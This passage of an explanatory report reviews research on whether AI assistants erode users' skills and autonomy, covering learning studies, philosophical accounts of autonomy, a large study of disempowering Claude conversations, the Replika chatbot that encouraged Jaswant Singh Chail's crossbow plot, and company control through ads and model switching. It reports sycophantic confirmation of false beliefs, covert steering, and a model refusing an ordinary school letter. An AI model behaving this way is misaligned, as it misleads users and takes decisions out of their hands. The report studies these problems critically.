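Students' own impressions are a poor substitute for such tests. *The association between generative AI use and university students' critical thinking* (Yan, Fang and Zou, 2026) surveyed 421 Chinese undergraduates and found that those who used AI more rated their own critical thinking higher. The survey can't show whether AI made them better thinkers or confident students use more AI. At Middlebury, students who hadn't been allowed AI guessed that it would have raised their scores on the second test by 25.5 points, more than six times the measured effect.

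### Less time on the problems a chatbot can solve

Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same amount of time, but students working at home can finish early. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) studied whether they do, using ten years of records from ALEKS, a commercial platform for practising mathematics. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require students to read and move points on a graph. Anything that changed for all students, such as a new curriculum, should have affected both kinds of problem.

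In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9 per cent relative to graph problems. It fell by 31.3 per cent among high school students and 9.0 per cent among middle school students, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds. Response times on a separate placement test also fell, but only when students took it unsupervised.

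Rismanchian and colleagues used randomly chosen questions in the same placement test to measure what students remembered. Under supervision, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems. If 60 per cent of students used to get a question right, about 53 per cent would after a fall of that size. The estimate comes from only 6,698 answers and is very uncertain; the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 46 to just under 60 per cent. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85 per cent.

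Rismanchian and colleagues interpret this as cognitive surrender on a large scale, and argue that only AI could make unsupervised scores rise while supervised scores fell. The rise is good evidence that students get help from AI during unsupervised tests. But that help would raise scores whether or not students knew less than before, so the rise doesn't explain why supervised scores fell. If students had become weaker readers, for example, they would also have done worse on word problems than on graphs.

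The records don't show which students used AI, and the data on study time and test results come from different groups of students. Four of the five researchers work for the company that owns ALEKS, and the fifth has been an intern there. The evidence that study time fell is therefore much stronger than the evidence that students know less.

Even so, the two findings about students can both be true. At Middlebury, the control group scored roughly 19 percentage points higher on the topic a week later than before it started, and access to AI added 3.9 points, about a fifth of that gain. If students learned 20 per cent more per minute but spent 27 per cent fewer minutes, they would learn 12 per cent less overall (1.20 × 0.73 = 0.88). This calculation is crude, because the subjects and tests differ and learning isn't proportional to time. But it shows why an experiment that fixes study time can't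 determine whether students with AI at home end up knowing more.

### Skills that people already had

Most of these studies are about learning something new or practising something half-remembered. The best-known evidence that AI erodes an established skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. According to Margondai and colleagues, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed experienced doctors at several centres that had introduced AI to help spot them. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of those they did without AI afterwards.

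The AI wasn't assigned at random, and critics pointed out that patients before and after its introduction differed in ways that affect how many growths there are to find. The study included only 19 doctors and didn't report how long they spent examining the bowel. Adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths didn't fall significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had become worse at looking. The study isn't good evidence that detection fell by a fifth, but a loss that large would be serious enough to justify a better study.

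*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), an MIT preprint by Kosmyna and colleagues, measured electrical activity in the brains of 54 people as they wrote essays with a chatbot, with a search engine or with neither. Connections between brain regions appeared weaker the more outside help people had. In the first session, 83 per cent of the chatbot users couldn't accurately quote from the essay they had just written.

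In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) raise serious objections. They estimate that the design needed about 159 people. The analysis also involved up to 1,000 statistical comparisons. Without correction, about 50 of these would appear significant by chance, and Stanković and colleagues couldn't establish how consistently the researchers had corrected for this. They also note that weaker connectivity may reflect a change in attention or strategy instead of less thinking. Reciting a sentence is a poor test of understanding, especially if the chatbot may have written it.

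Only the fourth session came close to an unaided test, because people who had used the chatbot now wrote without it. Eighteen people took part in that session, including those who switched from writing unaided to using the chatbot. The preprint gives contradictory results on whether the former chatbot users quoted their essays more or less accurately than the other group. It can't support the popular claim that ChatGPT damages people's ability to think.

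Some evidence also suggests that people can keep what they learn from an assistant at work. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting tool improved the work senior patent lawyers later did without it, but not the work of junior ones. Experienced lawyers may be better at seeing why a draft is good, though one study isn't enough to establish that.

### What happened with calculators

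People had similar worries about earlier aids, and the best evidence on calculators is reassuring. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which pupils who used calculators improved at both calculation and problem-solving. But pupils with a calculator still have to work out which sum to do, and a chatbot may do that for them too, leaving them nothing to practise.

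The largest body of evidence on technology in general also suggests that it isn't harmful. Benge and Scullin (2025) combined 57 studies of more than 400,000 older adults and found that those who used computers, phones and similar technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. Technology may keep people mentally active or help them stay in touch with friends. But people whose memory is failing may also give up on devices they can no longer manage, which would produce the same pattern even if technology didn't benefit the brain. The findings also may not apply to AI assistants, because nearly all of the technology these people used didn't do tasks such as writing letters for them.

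Satellite navigation takes over more of the task than a calculator does. People who habitually rely on it have worse spatial memory, and a steeper decline in it over three years. This finding is also a correlation, but it suggests that it is risky to use calculators to predict the effects of a tool that does the whole task.

### The limits of a short experiment

Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the assistant, so they don't know whether the loss lasts an hour, let alone a week, or whether it grows with daily use. Their results are compatible with a short slump after losing a convenient tool, which would matter little because people might get used to working alone again. They are also compatible with a loss of 6 points that builds up with every month of use, which would be alarming.

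Short experiments also miss what people do with the time they save. A programmer who lets an assistant handle Trio may learn less about Trio but spend the afternoon on a more important part of the project. The quiz would measure only the first effect. After several years, that programmer might know less about individual tools and more about designing large systems, or less about both.

Companies have far longer records, but these mostly show people working with the assistant available. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a "stock–formation gap" between usage data, which cover huge numbers of people but mainly record them applying skills they already have, and experiments, which can detect whether new skills form but are far too small to follow a generation of workers. Closing the gap would take trials that give people assistants for months and periodically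 test them without the assistants. Such trials are expensive, and it would be hard to keep a control group away from AI for a year. Researchers could instead compare groups given different kinds of assistant, as Bastani and colleagues did.

### When a lost skill matters

Few people can still work out a square root by hand, and hardly anyone suffers for it. If an assistant were always available and always right, people could lose many other skills with little harm.

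Assistants do fail, however, and the damage depends partly on whether the task can wait. A tenant whose assistant is down can answer the landlord tomorrow, but a pilot can't postpone a landing. Margondai and colleagues report that automation has left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. Pilots need those abilities when the automation fails, but because failures are rare, they get little practice at handling them unless an airline arranges it.

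Even an assistant that is always available can be wrong, and people need some skill to notice. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the AI group was weakest at finding errors, the ability a programmer most needs when supervising AI-written code. Hamsa Bastani makes the same point in Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, saying that people who use AI as a crutch may never "build those fundamental skills" they need to use it well. This argument weakens as assistants improve, because people who overrule a very accurate system often replace right answers with wrong ones. It remains strong wherever assistants make mistakes that a trained person would catch.

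For children, the main concern is that they may never acquire a skill at all. Liu and colleagues point out that a pupil who hasn't mastered fractions can't go on to algebra, even if a machine can do both. An adult who is rusty can revise fractions in an evening, but the pupil may sit through a year of lessons without following them. Recovery time also matters for professionals. A programmer can relearn Trio in an afternoon, but a doctor who stops recognising early growths may need months of supervised practice, and patients could be harmed before anyone notices the problem.

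Writing a letter and judging one are also different abilities. A tenant who can no longer draft a reply to the landlord has lost little, as long as they still notice when the assistant's draft gives away their right to dispute the next rent increase.

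## Checking whether beliefs and choices remain the user's own

A tenant who can still write and judge a letter may send one that puts somebody else's priorities ahead of their own. Autonomy, or governing oneself by one's own reasons and values, is therefore different from skill. It is also harder to test, since there is no set of correct answers to check a person's values against. Researchers have to decide what makes a choice the user's own before they can look for signs that it isn't, and philosophers have proposed several incompatible answers.

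### Three accounts of autonomy

Modern accounts of autonomy try to separate the influences that leave a choice one's own from those that don't. The word has traditionally suggested independence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*. That independence can't mean deciding without any influence, because then nobody who asked a friend for advice would be autonomous.

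Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper on free will examines how a person's desires relate to one another. In *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, Sider defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, a person's will as the desire that produces action, and a second-order volition as a wish that a particular desire be one's will. Frankfurt imagines an addict who craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving. If the addict takes the drug because of the craving, "a force other than his own" moves him, as quoted in course notes from Pomona College. On this view, a person has free will when they bring their will into line with their second-order volitions. Philosophers have since used the same idea to define autonomy. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* describes it as the capacity to assess one's basic desires and values critically, revise them where there is reason to,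 and act on the ones one endorses.

A person might reject a second-order volition on further thought, so they would need a third-order volition to approve it, and so on without end. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes two replies to this objection. Frankfurt gives a "structural" reply, based only on how a person's desires fit together. Gerald Dworkin gives a "procedural" reply, based also on how the person came to have them. For Dworkin, endorsement doesn't count if it results from deception or manipulation.

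Joseph Raz's account of autonomy depends more on a person's circumstances than Frankfurt's does. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz describes an autonomous person as part-author of their own life. Penner's *Taking Raz Seriously* lists the conditions for this: the mental capacity to shape a life, an adequate range of significant options, and independence, by which Raz means freedom from coercion and manipulation by others. A prisoner who wholeheartedly accepts prison might count as autonomous on Frankfurt's account, but hardly on Raz's.

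Relational accounts start from the self that does the choosing. In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou describe a self that forms through its dealings with parents, partners, colleagues and tools, so its preferences arise from those relationships instead of preceding them. Some relational philosophers add that to be autonomous, a person must regard themselves as entitled to judge. In a 1994 paper, Paul Benson described a woman who, on the advice of a doctor and a husband she trusts, stops trusting herself. She can still reflect, and she may even approve of how she formed her new opinion of herself, but Benson denies that she is autonomous.

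Raz's account is partly relational. He called autonomy "in part a social ideal", and *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* argues that his view is more deeply relational than other philosophers may have realized.

### One message, several verdicts

Suppose the tenant lives with a partner and has quarrelled with them about money for months. Over two weeks, the tenant describes the quarrels to an assistant and asks whether to leave. The assistant calls the partner's behaviour manipulative and recommends leaving. It drafts a message ending the relationship, and the tenant sends it unchanged.

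If the tenant sent it in a rage while wishing not to act on that rage, they would resemble Frankfurt's addict. The accounts disagree more about calmer versions of the story:

| What happened | Frankfurt | Dworkin | Raz | Relational accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tenant had already decided, had somewhere to go, and only wanted help with the wording | The tenant's own choice | The tenant's own choice | The tenant's own choice | The tenant's own choice |
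| The assistant agreed with every complaint until the tenant felt sure, and the tenant stands by the decision | The tenant's own choice | Not the tenant's own, if the agreement undermined reflection | Depends on whether this was manipulation | Depends on whether anyone else could question the story |
| The tenant had thought it over for a year, but has nowhere else to live | The tenant's own choice | The tenant's own choice | Not fully autonomous, for lack of adequate options | Doubtful, because the tenant relies on the partner for a home |
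| The tenant has come to believe that the assistant judges their life better than they can | The tenant's own choice, if they endorse deferring | Depends on what produced the belief | Doubtful, if the tenant no longer helps to shape their own life | Not the tenant's own, on Benson's view |

These verdicts require different evidence. A researcher could apply Frankfurt's account by interviewing the tenant. Dworkin's account would also require the transcript, Raz's would require facts about rents and savings, and a relational account would require knowing who else the tenant still talks to.

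Raz's condition is hard to apply to an assistant that agrees with everything, because manipulation usually involves somebody who wants a result. Nobody at the company wanted this tenant to leave this partner. The model agreed because its training had made agreement likely. If manipulation requires an intention, the tenant wasn't manipulated and Raz's condition is met. If influence counts as manipulation when it works without giving the tenant better reasons, the condition isn't met. The intention matters for deciding whom to blame, but the lack of good reasons seems more important for a tenant who wants to know whether the decision was theirs.

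A single conversation can also both help and harm autonomy. An assistant that told the tenant about emergency housing would add to their options, which matters on Raz's account of autonomy, even if its constant agreement had weakened their reflection.

### Looking for distortion in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest attempt to find such effects in ordinary use, examines 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. It calls people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. It defines values as lasting principles that guide a person across many situations.

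The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might distort their beliefs by convincing them that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might distort their value judgement by pressing them to put economic needs above wildlife when they care more about wildlife. Even if they see the forest accurately and value it, the assistant could distort their action if they are short of time and let it write a public comment that misstates their position.

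This definition is closest to the accounts based on endorsement, but it adds accurate belief. It deliberately leaves out Raz's condition about options, since Sharma and colleagues hold that even a prisoner can be empowered within their situation. A tenant who understood that they couldn't afford to leave would therefore count as empowered. Losing a skill counts as disempowering only if the person needs it to see, value or act accurately, so losing the ability to navigate by the stars doesn't count.

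A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion in conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with negligible relevance, such as purely technical work. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. It also rated four conditions that might make distortion more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence and vulnerability. Software then grouped summaries of similar conversations so the researchers could study patterns without reading individual chats.

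The rates in the table come from Anthropic's summary of the research.

| Potential for distortion of | What counts as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms delusions or supplies made-up information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically hands moral judgement to the AI | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions and actions in different parts of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

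Distortion of actions is the rarest kind at the severe level but the most common when moderate cases are included, at about 1 conversation in 110. To count as severe, it must form a pattern across a person's life, which one conversation seldom shows. The tenant's message would probably be moderate at most, because it concerns a single decision, though an important one. The severe rates are therefore a poor measure of how often people let an assistant script something that matters to them.

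The rates also vary widely by topic. About 40 per cent of the conversations involved software development, where well under 1 per cent had moderate or severe potential for any kind of distortion. The rate was about 8 per cent for relationships and lifestyle, and about 5 per cent each for health and for society and culture. The risk is therefore much lower than average for someone who uses an assistant to fix spreadsheets, and much higher for someone who uses it to think about a marriage.

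In the conversations about beliefs, the AI mostly confirmed what users already thought, and outright fabrication was rare. The beliefs were most often about other people's thoughts and feelings, which a model can't reliably infer from one side of a quarrel. In the conversations about value judgements, the AI typically judged someone's character, calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic", and users nearly always asked it to. In those about actions, it usually wrote complete scripts, most often for personal relationships. It gave some users the text of a romantic message and a time to send it.

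### From potential to harm

A conversation can be rated high for potential even if nothing went wrong. A partner the AI calls abusive may really be abusive, and saying so plainly may help the user trust their own perceptions again. The classifier has no independent evidence about the partner, so it can't distinguish this conversation from one in which the AI mislabelled an ordinary quarrel as abuse.

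Sharma and colleagues therefore also looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found signs of distorted belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations, about a tenth as many as had moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs. They found signs of distorted action in 0.018 per cent, about a fiftieth as many as had the same potential to distort actions. They found no signs of distorted value judgements. Some users who had sent AI-drafted messages wrote "it wasn't me" or that they should have listened to their intuition, much like the complaint of Frankfurt's addict.

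These rates are probably too low, since a user who regrets a message may never return to tell the assistant. Press reports have overstated them. Futurism wrote that 1 in 1,300 conversations "led to reality distortion", but that figure counts conversations with severe potential for distortion. Signs of distorted belief appeared in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, even with moderate cases included.

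The automated judging adds uncertainty that is hard to quantify. More than 95 per cent of Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's. But on a four-level scale, a classifier that called every conversation "mild" would be within one level of all the "none", "mild" and "moderate" cases, so the figure is weak evidence of how well Claude recognises severe ones. The initial screening also discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. All the data came from one company's consumer service, and other assistants may behave differently or attract different users. The relative rates, such as the large gap between relationships and programming, are more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

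### Approval, regret and the trend

Users can rate Claude's responses with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues applied the same classifiers to more than 500,000 rated interactions and found that interactions with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. This was true for distortion of beliefs, of value judgements and of actions.

Conversations got much less approval than average when there were signs that the user's value judgements or actions had actually become distorted, but more than average when there were signs of distorted beliefs. Someone who regrets sending a message knows something went wrong, while someone who has adopted a false belief usually thinks they have learned something. User ratings can therefore reveal some failures of autonomy, but they are least useful when the user is deceived.

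The ratings don't prove that people want assistants to distort their thinking. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply, and some may have approved of a conversation because it helped them. But developers have long used human ratings in training, so this pattern could lead them to reward the wrong replies. The researchers tested this with a preference model, which predicts the replies people will prefer. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that invited disempowering answers, and kept the 360 most likely to produce them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then generated 32 replies to each, and the preference model chose among them. The share of disempowering answers changed little when the model had more replies to choose from. This kind of training seems neither to cause the problem on its own nor to remove it.

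The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the rise continued over several months, so the new models can't be the whole explanation. A shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the rise either, because the rate also rose within those topics. Users may have grown more willing to confide in the assistant. Better models may also have given people fewer simple errors to complain about, which would make troubling conversations a larger share of the feedback even if they hadn't become more common.

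### What changes when the assistant takes a side

Records of conversations can't show what a user would have thought without the assistant, but researchers can find out through experiments that compare people whose assistants differ in one respect. Shaw and Nave did this with puzzles. Questions about values have no correct answers to count, so researchers have to compare what people decide after hearing from assistants with different leanings.

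Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Sharma and colleagues cite Cheng and colleagues (2025), who found that in real conflicts between people, talking to a sycophantic model made users less willing to repair the relationship. The assistant could therefore push the tenant towards leaving without arguing for it. If it agrees that the partner was unfair, the tenant may be less inclined to apologise, and the next quarrel will then be more evidence that the relationship is failing.

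An assistant can also influence people through the words it offers them. *Co-writing with opinionated language models affects users' views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) reports that a model favouring one side of an issue shifted the opinions people expressed in texts they wrote with it. A shift in the text doesn't by itself show that the writer's own opinion changed. If the tenant's message calls the relationship "toxic" when the tenant never thought so, the message misrepresents them, but they may also come to believe it because they read it in their own message. To find out whether they had, a researcher would have to ask for the tenant's opinion later, when the tenant no longer had the text in front of them.

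Sharma and colleagues also cite studies by Anderson and colleagues (2024) and by Padmakumar and He (2024), which found that writing and generating ideas with AI can make people's work more alike. Only someone who compares many people's work could notice this. If 100 people each ask for help with ending a relationship, and 60 of them send a message about needing to focus on themselves, each of the 60 may think that the sentence fits. Schiller and colleagues suggest that people's work becomes more alike because the output of generative AI tends towards an average and rarely reflects the user's own position in the world.

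However, sameness is weak evidence of lost autonomy. People who reason well from the same facts also reach the same conclusions, and people copied condolences from greeting cards long before AI. On Frankfurt's account, nothing is wrong as long as each person endorses what they sent. The better reason for concern is that people often find out what they think by trying to write it down. The tenant might have started a message about money and realised halfway through that they were lonely. A finished draft takes away that chance, and the tenant may approve of the draft only because they never realised they were lonely.

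### Deferring to a better adviser

None of this makes it wrong to rely on advice. A patient who follows a doctor's advice may be exercising autonomy, since they want to be well and have good reason to think the doctor knows how. Sharma and colleagues use the same example to explain the potential for disempowerment. A doctor controls access to prescription drugs and shapes how patients understand their own illness, which gives the doctor the power to mislead them. Whether this disempowers a patient depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers their own interest. Medicine tries to ensure that doctors do so through long ethical training and by making patient autonomy a central principle.

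Philosophers have tried to define when deference is justified. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (Bye and Kuhlmann, 2026) summarises Raz's view that an authority is legitimate only where deferring to it helps people act better on reasons that already apply to them. Linda Zagzebski requires that the person still accept the authority's judgement after reflecting on it. Both tests allow the tenant to rely on an assistant for a point of housing law, because the law already applies to the tenant, who can look up the clause the assistant cites.

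The right decision about the partner, by contrast, depends on how much the tenant values loyalty, calm or independence, and on what the partner is like. The assistant has only the tenant's description of the partner, written during a bad fortnight. Even if it were far better at law than any lawyer, it might judge this relationship no better than a stranger would. A counsellor who hears only one side has the same problem, but a good one will point it out.

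People seem to follow an assistant's personal advice without much proof that it is good. In a randomised trial cited by Sharma and colleagues, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found that people readily took an AI's advice on personal matters but gained no discernible long-term benefit in well-being. If the advice were reliably better than people's own judgement, we would expect those who followed it to be better off, although people want more from a decision than well-being.

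Raz also held that autonomy is valuable only when a person uses it in pursuit of the good, so a state can remove some bad options without reducing its value. The same argument could defend an assistant that steers the tenant away from a cruel message. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* argues that Raz's claim is too strong. Even if Raz is right, it matters how the assistant steers. The tenant can still write the cruel message if the assistant openly declines to, but an assistant that writes something gentler and lets them believe it is what they asked for interferes with their independence, however good the result.

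### Mistaking what the assistant is

The argument from expert advice assumes that people know roughly what kind of adviser they have. But people often treat language models as if they had human minds, which researchers call anthropomorphism. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a possible "cognitive illusion that compromises epistemic autonomy", because users interpret what the system writes with a mistaken idea of what produced it. The review compares this to seeing faces in clouds. Fluent, responsive language gives the impression of a mind, and the impression may persist even when users know they are talking to a computer.

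Not every mistake about an assistant affects a decision. The tenant might wrongly imagine that it has a pleasant voice and still reason well about the partner. A useful test is whether the tenant would weigh the advice differently if they learned the truth. They probably would if they had thought "I'm worried about you" came from someone who had been thinking about them since yesterday, or had believed the assistant would tell them when they were in the wrong.

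The most harmful mistake of this kind may be treating an assistant's agreement as independent evidence. A friend who has met the partner and agrees with the tenant adds to what the tenant knew, but a model that has only the tenant's account may just be repeating it in firmer language. Asking a second assistant doesn't help much if it gets the same account and has the same tendency to agree. Some users in the Claude data who believed they had a special cosmic role cited matching replies from other companies' chatbots as further proof.

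### Delusions with two contributors

Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, argues that some false beliefs develop across a person and a chatbot together. Osler starts with Otto, whose notebook Clark and Chalmers counted as part of his memory. If Otto relied on a chatbot in the same way, and it listed a nonexistent "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art" among his favourite places, he would seem to remember the museum and might search Manhattan for it. On Osler's view, the error belongs to the whole process of remembering, which includes both Otto and the chatbot.

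In other cases, the person supplies the false belief and the chatbot reinforces it. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had spent weeks discussing the plan with Sarai, a chatbot companion he had created on Replika. He believed he was an assassin of the Sith, the villains in Star Wars, and wanted revenge for a massacre by British troops in India in 1919. Sarai told him that the plan was wise and he was well trained. When he asked whether it still loved him knowing that he was an assassin, it replied, "Absolutely I do." Doctors later judged that he was suffering from psychosis, and a court sentenced him for treason.

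Osler thinks Sarai stored and developed Chail's plans, as a journal might, but that Chail also experienced it as a "quasi-Other", something like another person. People check their sense of reality against others, for instance by asking whether anyone else can hear a ringing noise. A friend would probably have looked alarmed, but Chail got the reassurance of a second opinion from a system that had no independent view of the world.

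One case can't show how often this happens, or that Chail would have stayed at home without Sarai. He also had auditory hallucinations, which the chatbot didn't produce. But the Claude data suggest that the pattern isn't unique to him. In most groups of conversations that could distort beliefs, the distortion grew as the user made a claim, the AI confirmed it, and the user built on the confirmation. In one group of about 50 conversations, users came to hold elaborate false beliefs and appeared to act on them, for example by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages, and most expressed no regret.

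A philosopher who follows Rupert could describe all of this as a delusion in one person's head, supported from outside by a machine. Either way, treating the person without removing the chatbot would leave the source of confirmation in place. The case is a more serious problem for Frankfurt's account of autonomy, because Chail seems to have wanted to carry out his mission and to have wanted to be someone who would, so his desires may have fitted together very well. Explaining what was wrong requires something like Raz's condition about mental capacity, or Sharma and colleagues' requirement of accurate belief.

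### When intervention needs a justification

Cases like Chail's encourage companies and governments to remind users that the assistant isn't a person, cut long conversations short or remove companion features. Bye and Kuhlmann accept that the dangers are real, especially for children and people in crisis, but object that institutions now treat anyone who uses AI in a sustained or personal way as confused until proved otherwise. Many such users, including some autistic people and others who have difficulty with ordinary conversation, know exactly what a chatbot is and find that long conversations with it help them think.

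Bye and Kuhlmann's argument concerns who has the authority to interpret a person's experience. They argue that anyone who overrides a person's account of their own mind should first presume that the person is competent, then show sufficient grounds for overriding the account, state those grounds openly and remain willing to be corrected. They think the institutions have skipped these steps. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026, an estimated 800,000 users lost access to it, and many said it had mattered to them. According to the paper, their complaints were treated as further evidence that they were dependent, so they couldn't dispute the diagnosis without seeming to confirm it.

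Governments routinely regulate under uncertainty, and they don't interview every driver before setting a speed limit. Bye and Kuhlmann respond that regulators must still give reasons and weigh the drawbacks, and that warning people about a product differs from ruling on what a user is experiencing. For example, using a label to warn the tenant that assistants often agree too readily is different from telling them that the comfort they got from a conversation was a mistake.

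This seems right about comfort, which the tenant can judge best, but it is less convincing about the partner. Whether the partner hid money is a question of fact, and feeling sure of the answer doesn't make the tenant a better judge of it. In the feedback data, users' approval drops once they regret what they sent, so they do recognise some failures, but those who have adopted false beliefs go on approving. Respecting users as competent therefore can't mean treating their satisfaction as proof that an assistant has left their judgement intact.

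The demand for justification also permits stronger interventions in some cases than in others. If a person shows signs of psychosis or plans to hurt someone, an institution can point to specific evidence that their judgement has failed. Sharma and colleagues likewise write that immediate safety should come before empowerment when a user is in acute crisis. The tenant has given no such evidence. An assistant could still tell them that it has heard only one side of the quarrel, or ask what they would miss about the partner before it drafts the message. The tenant could ignore either interruption, so neither would override their judgement. Ending the conversation because it has become long and personal would need a much stronger justification, particularly if the tenant has nobody else to talk to that night.

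## Finding out who controls the assistant

A tenant can ask an assistant to raise doubts before it drafts an angry message, but the company that runs the assistant decides whether it will still do so next month. The company chooses the model, writes the standing instructions, stores the memory, and owns or rents the computers the assistant runs on. Anyone choosing an assistant can ask six questions to find out how much control this leaves them.

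| Question | Where to look | What the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read the stored memory? | Rules on staff access, advertising and legal demands | What is safe to tell it |
| How does the provider earn money? | Whether the plan carries ads, and what the company uses to select them | Which recommendations need a second opinion |
| Whose instructions win in a conflict? | The company's published rules, and whether it tells users when it overrides them | How far to trust that a reply is an honest attempt at the request |
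| Who can alter or withdraw the model? | Past withdrawals and the notice users got | How much work to build around it |
| Can the user move the memory elsewhere? | A trial export, made before it is needed | What leaving would cost |
| What may it do without asking? | Its permissions in mail, payment and other accounts | How much damage a mistake could do |

### Who reads the memory, and who pays

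A stored memory can include things the user never said. At the end of 2025, ChatGPT showed Blashki three themes it had found in 909 conversations, and Blashki accepted them "without question". Blashki also expects assistants to infer stress or low mood from changes in what a person asks about. An employer or insurer might find such inferences more useful than anything the user chose to record, so users can only partly protect themselves by being careful about what they type.

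Deleting a conversation only partly protects the user. In May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, because news publishers suing it over copyright wanted them as possible evidence. The order lasted until September.

Advertising gives the company its own reason to interpret what users say. ChatGPT has carried ads since February 2026, although Altman once called the idea dystopian (The Decoder, *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*). Ad revenue reached a rate of $1 billion a year in under 200 days (OpenAI, *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026). ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users (OpenAI, *Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026), so ads bring in less than a dollar a year per user, and OpenAI has plenty of room to sell more.

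The ads appear on the free plan and the cheaper Go plan. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) explains that a language model works out what the user wants from several turns of conversation, and that advertisers bid for the space in an auction. Suppose a tenant asks about a rent increase, then about deposits, then about the size of a van. The model could infer from these questions together, though not from any one of them, that the tenant may be about to move, and a removal firm could bid to reach them.

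Sources differ on whether memory affects which ads ChatGPT users see. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* includes past chats and memory among the influences, while Pogorelec's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (2026) reports that ads depend on the current topic and not on memories. The difference may be regional, since Pogorelec's article appeared on the day OpenAI opened ad sales in Europe, and according to an OpenAI help page, personalised ads are not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Elsewhere, users can turn personalisation off, but they still get ads based on the current conversation.

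OpenAI says that advertisers never see conversations, only total views and clicks. It also says, in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe*, that it labels ads, keeps them separate from answers and doesn't let them influence what ChatGPT says. The promise that ads don't influence answers matters most, because people can discount a labelled ad but not a slanted recommendation. Researchers could test it by putting the same questions to free and paid accounts and counting how often advertisers' products appear. Even if the counts matched, a company that sells ads would still earn more when people talk for longer, or talk more about things they might buy.

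### When the company overrules the user

Every company puts some of its own rules above the user's wishes, such as a rule against helping to build a bomb. Users need to know how far those rules go and when the company is applying them. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to a model that reasons for longer, which may well be safer for someone in distress. Late that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. But this meant that a tenant describing a quarrel could have received advice from a model they hadn't chosen. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) lists this switching among the grievances of people attached to GPT-4o.

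In his August essay for Meta, Zuckerberg complains about a different kind of override. He says a leading model refused to help write a letter to prospective parents at a school on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. That would be irritating, but the writer would know about it and could use another assistant. A model that wrote the letter but quietly played down the tests would be harder to catch. One way to look for hidden conflicts is to ask an assistant for something that would cost its maker money, such as a comparison with a cheaper rival or instructions for cancelling the subscription.

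### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. OpenAI removed it in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, then restored it for paying users within days. Altman admitted that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on for their work "was a mistake" (quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*). On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, which gave users 15 days' notice. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates the model's popularity among paying users, because it also counts free users, who couldn't choose it.

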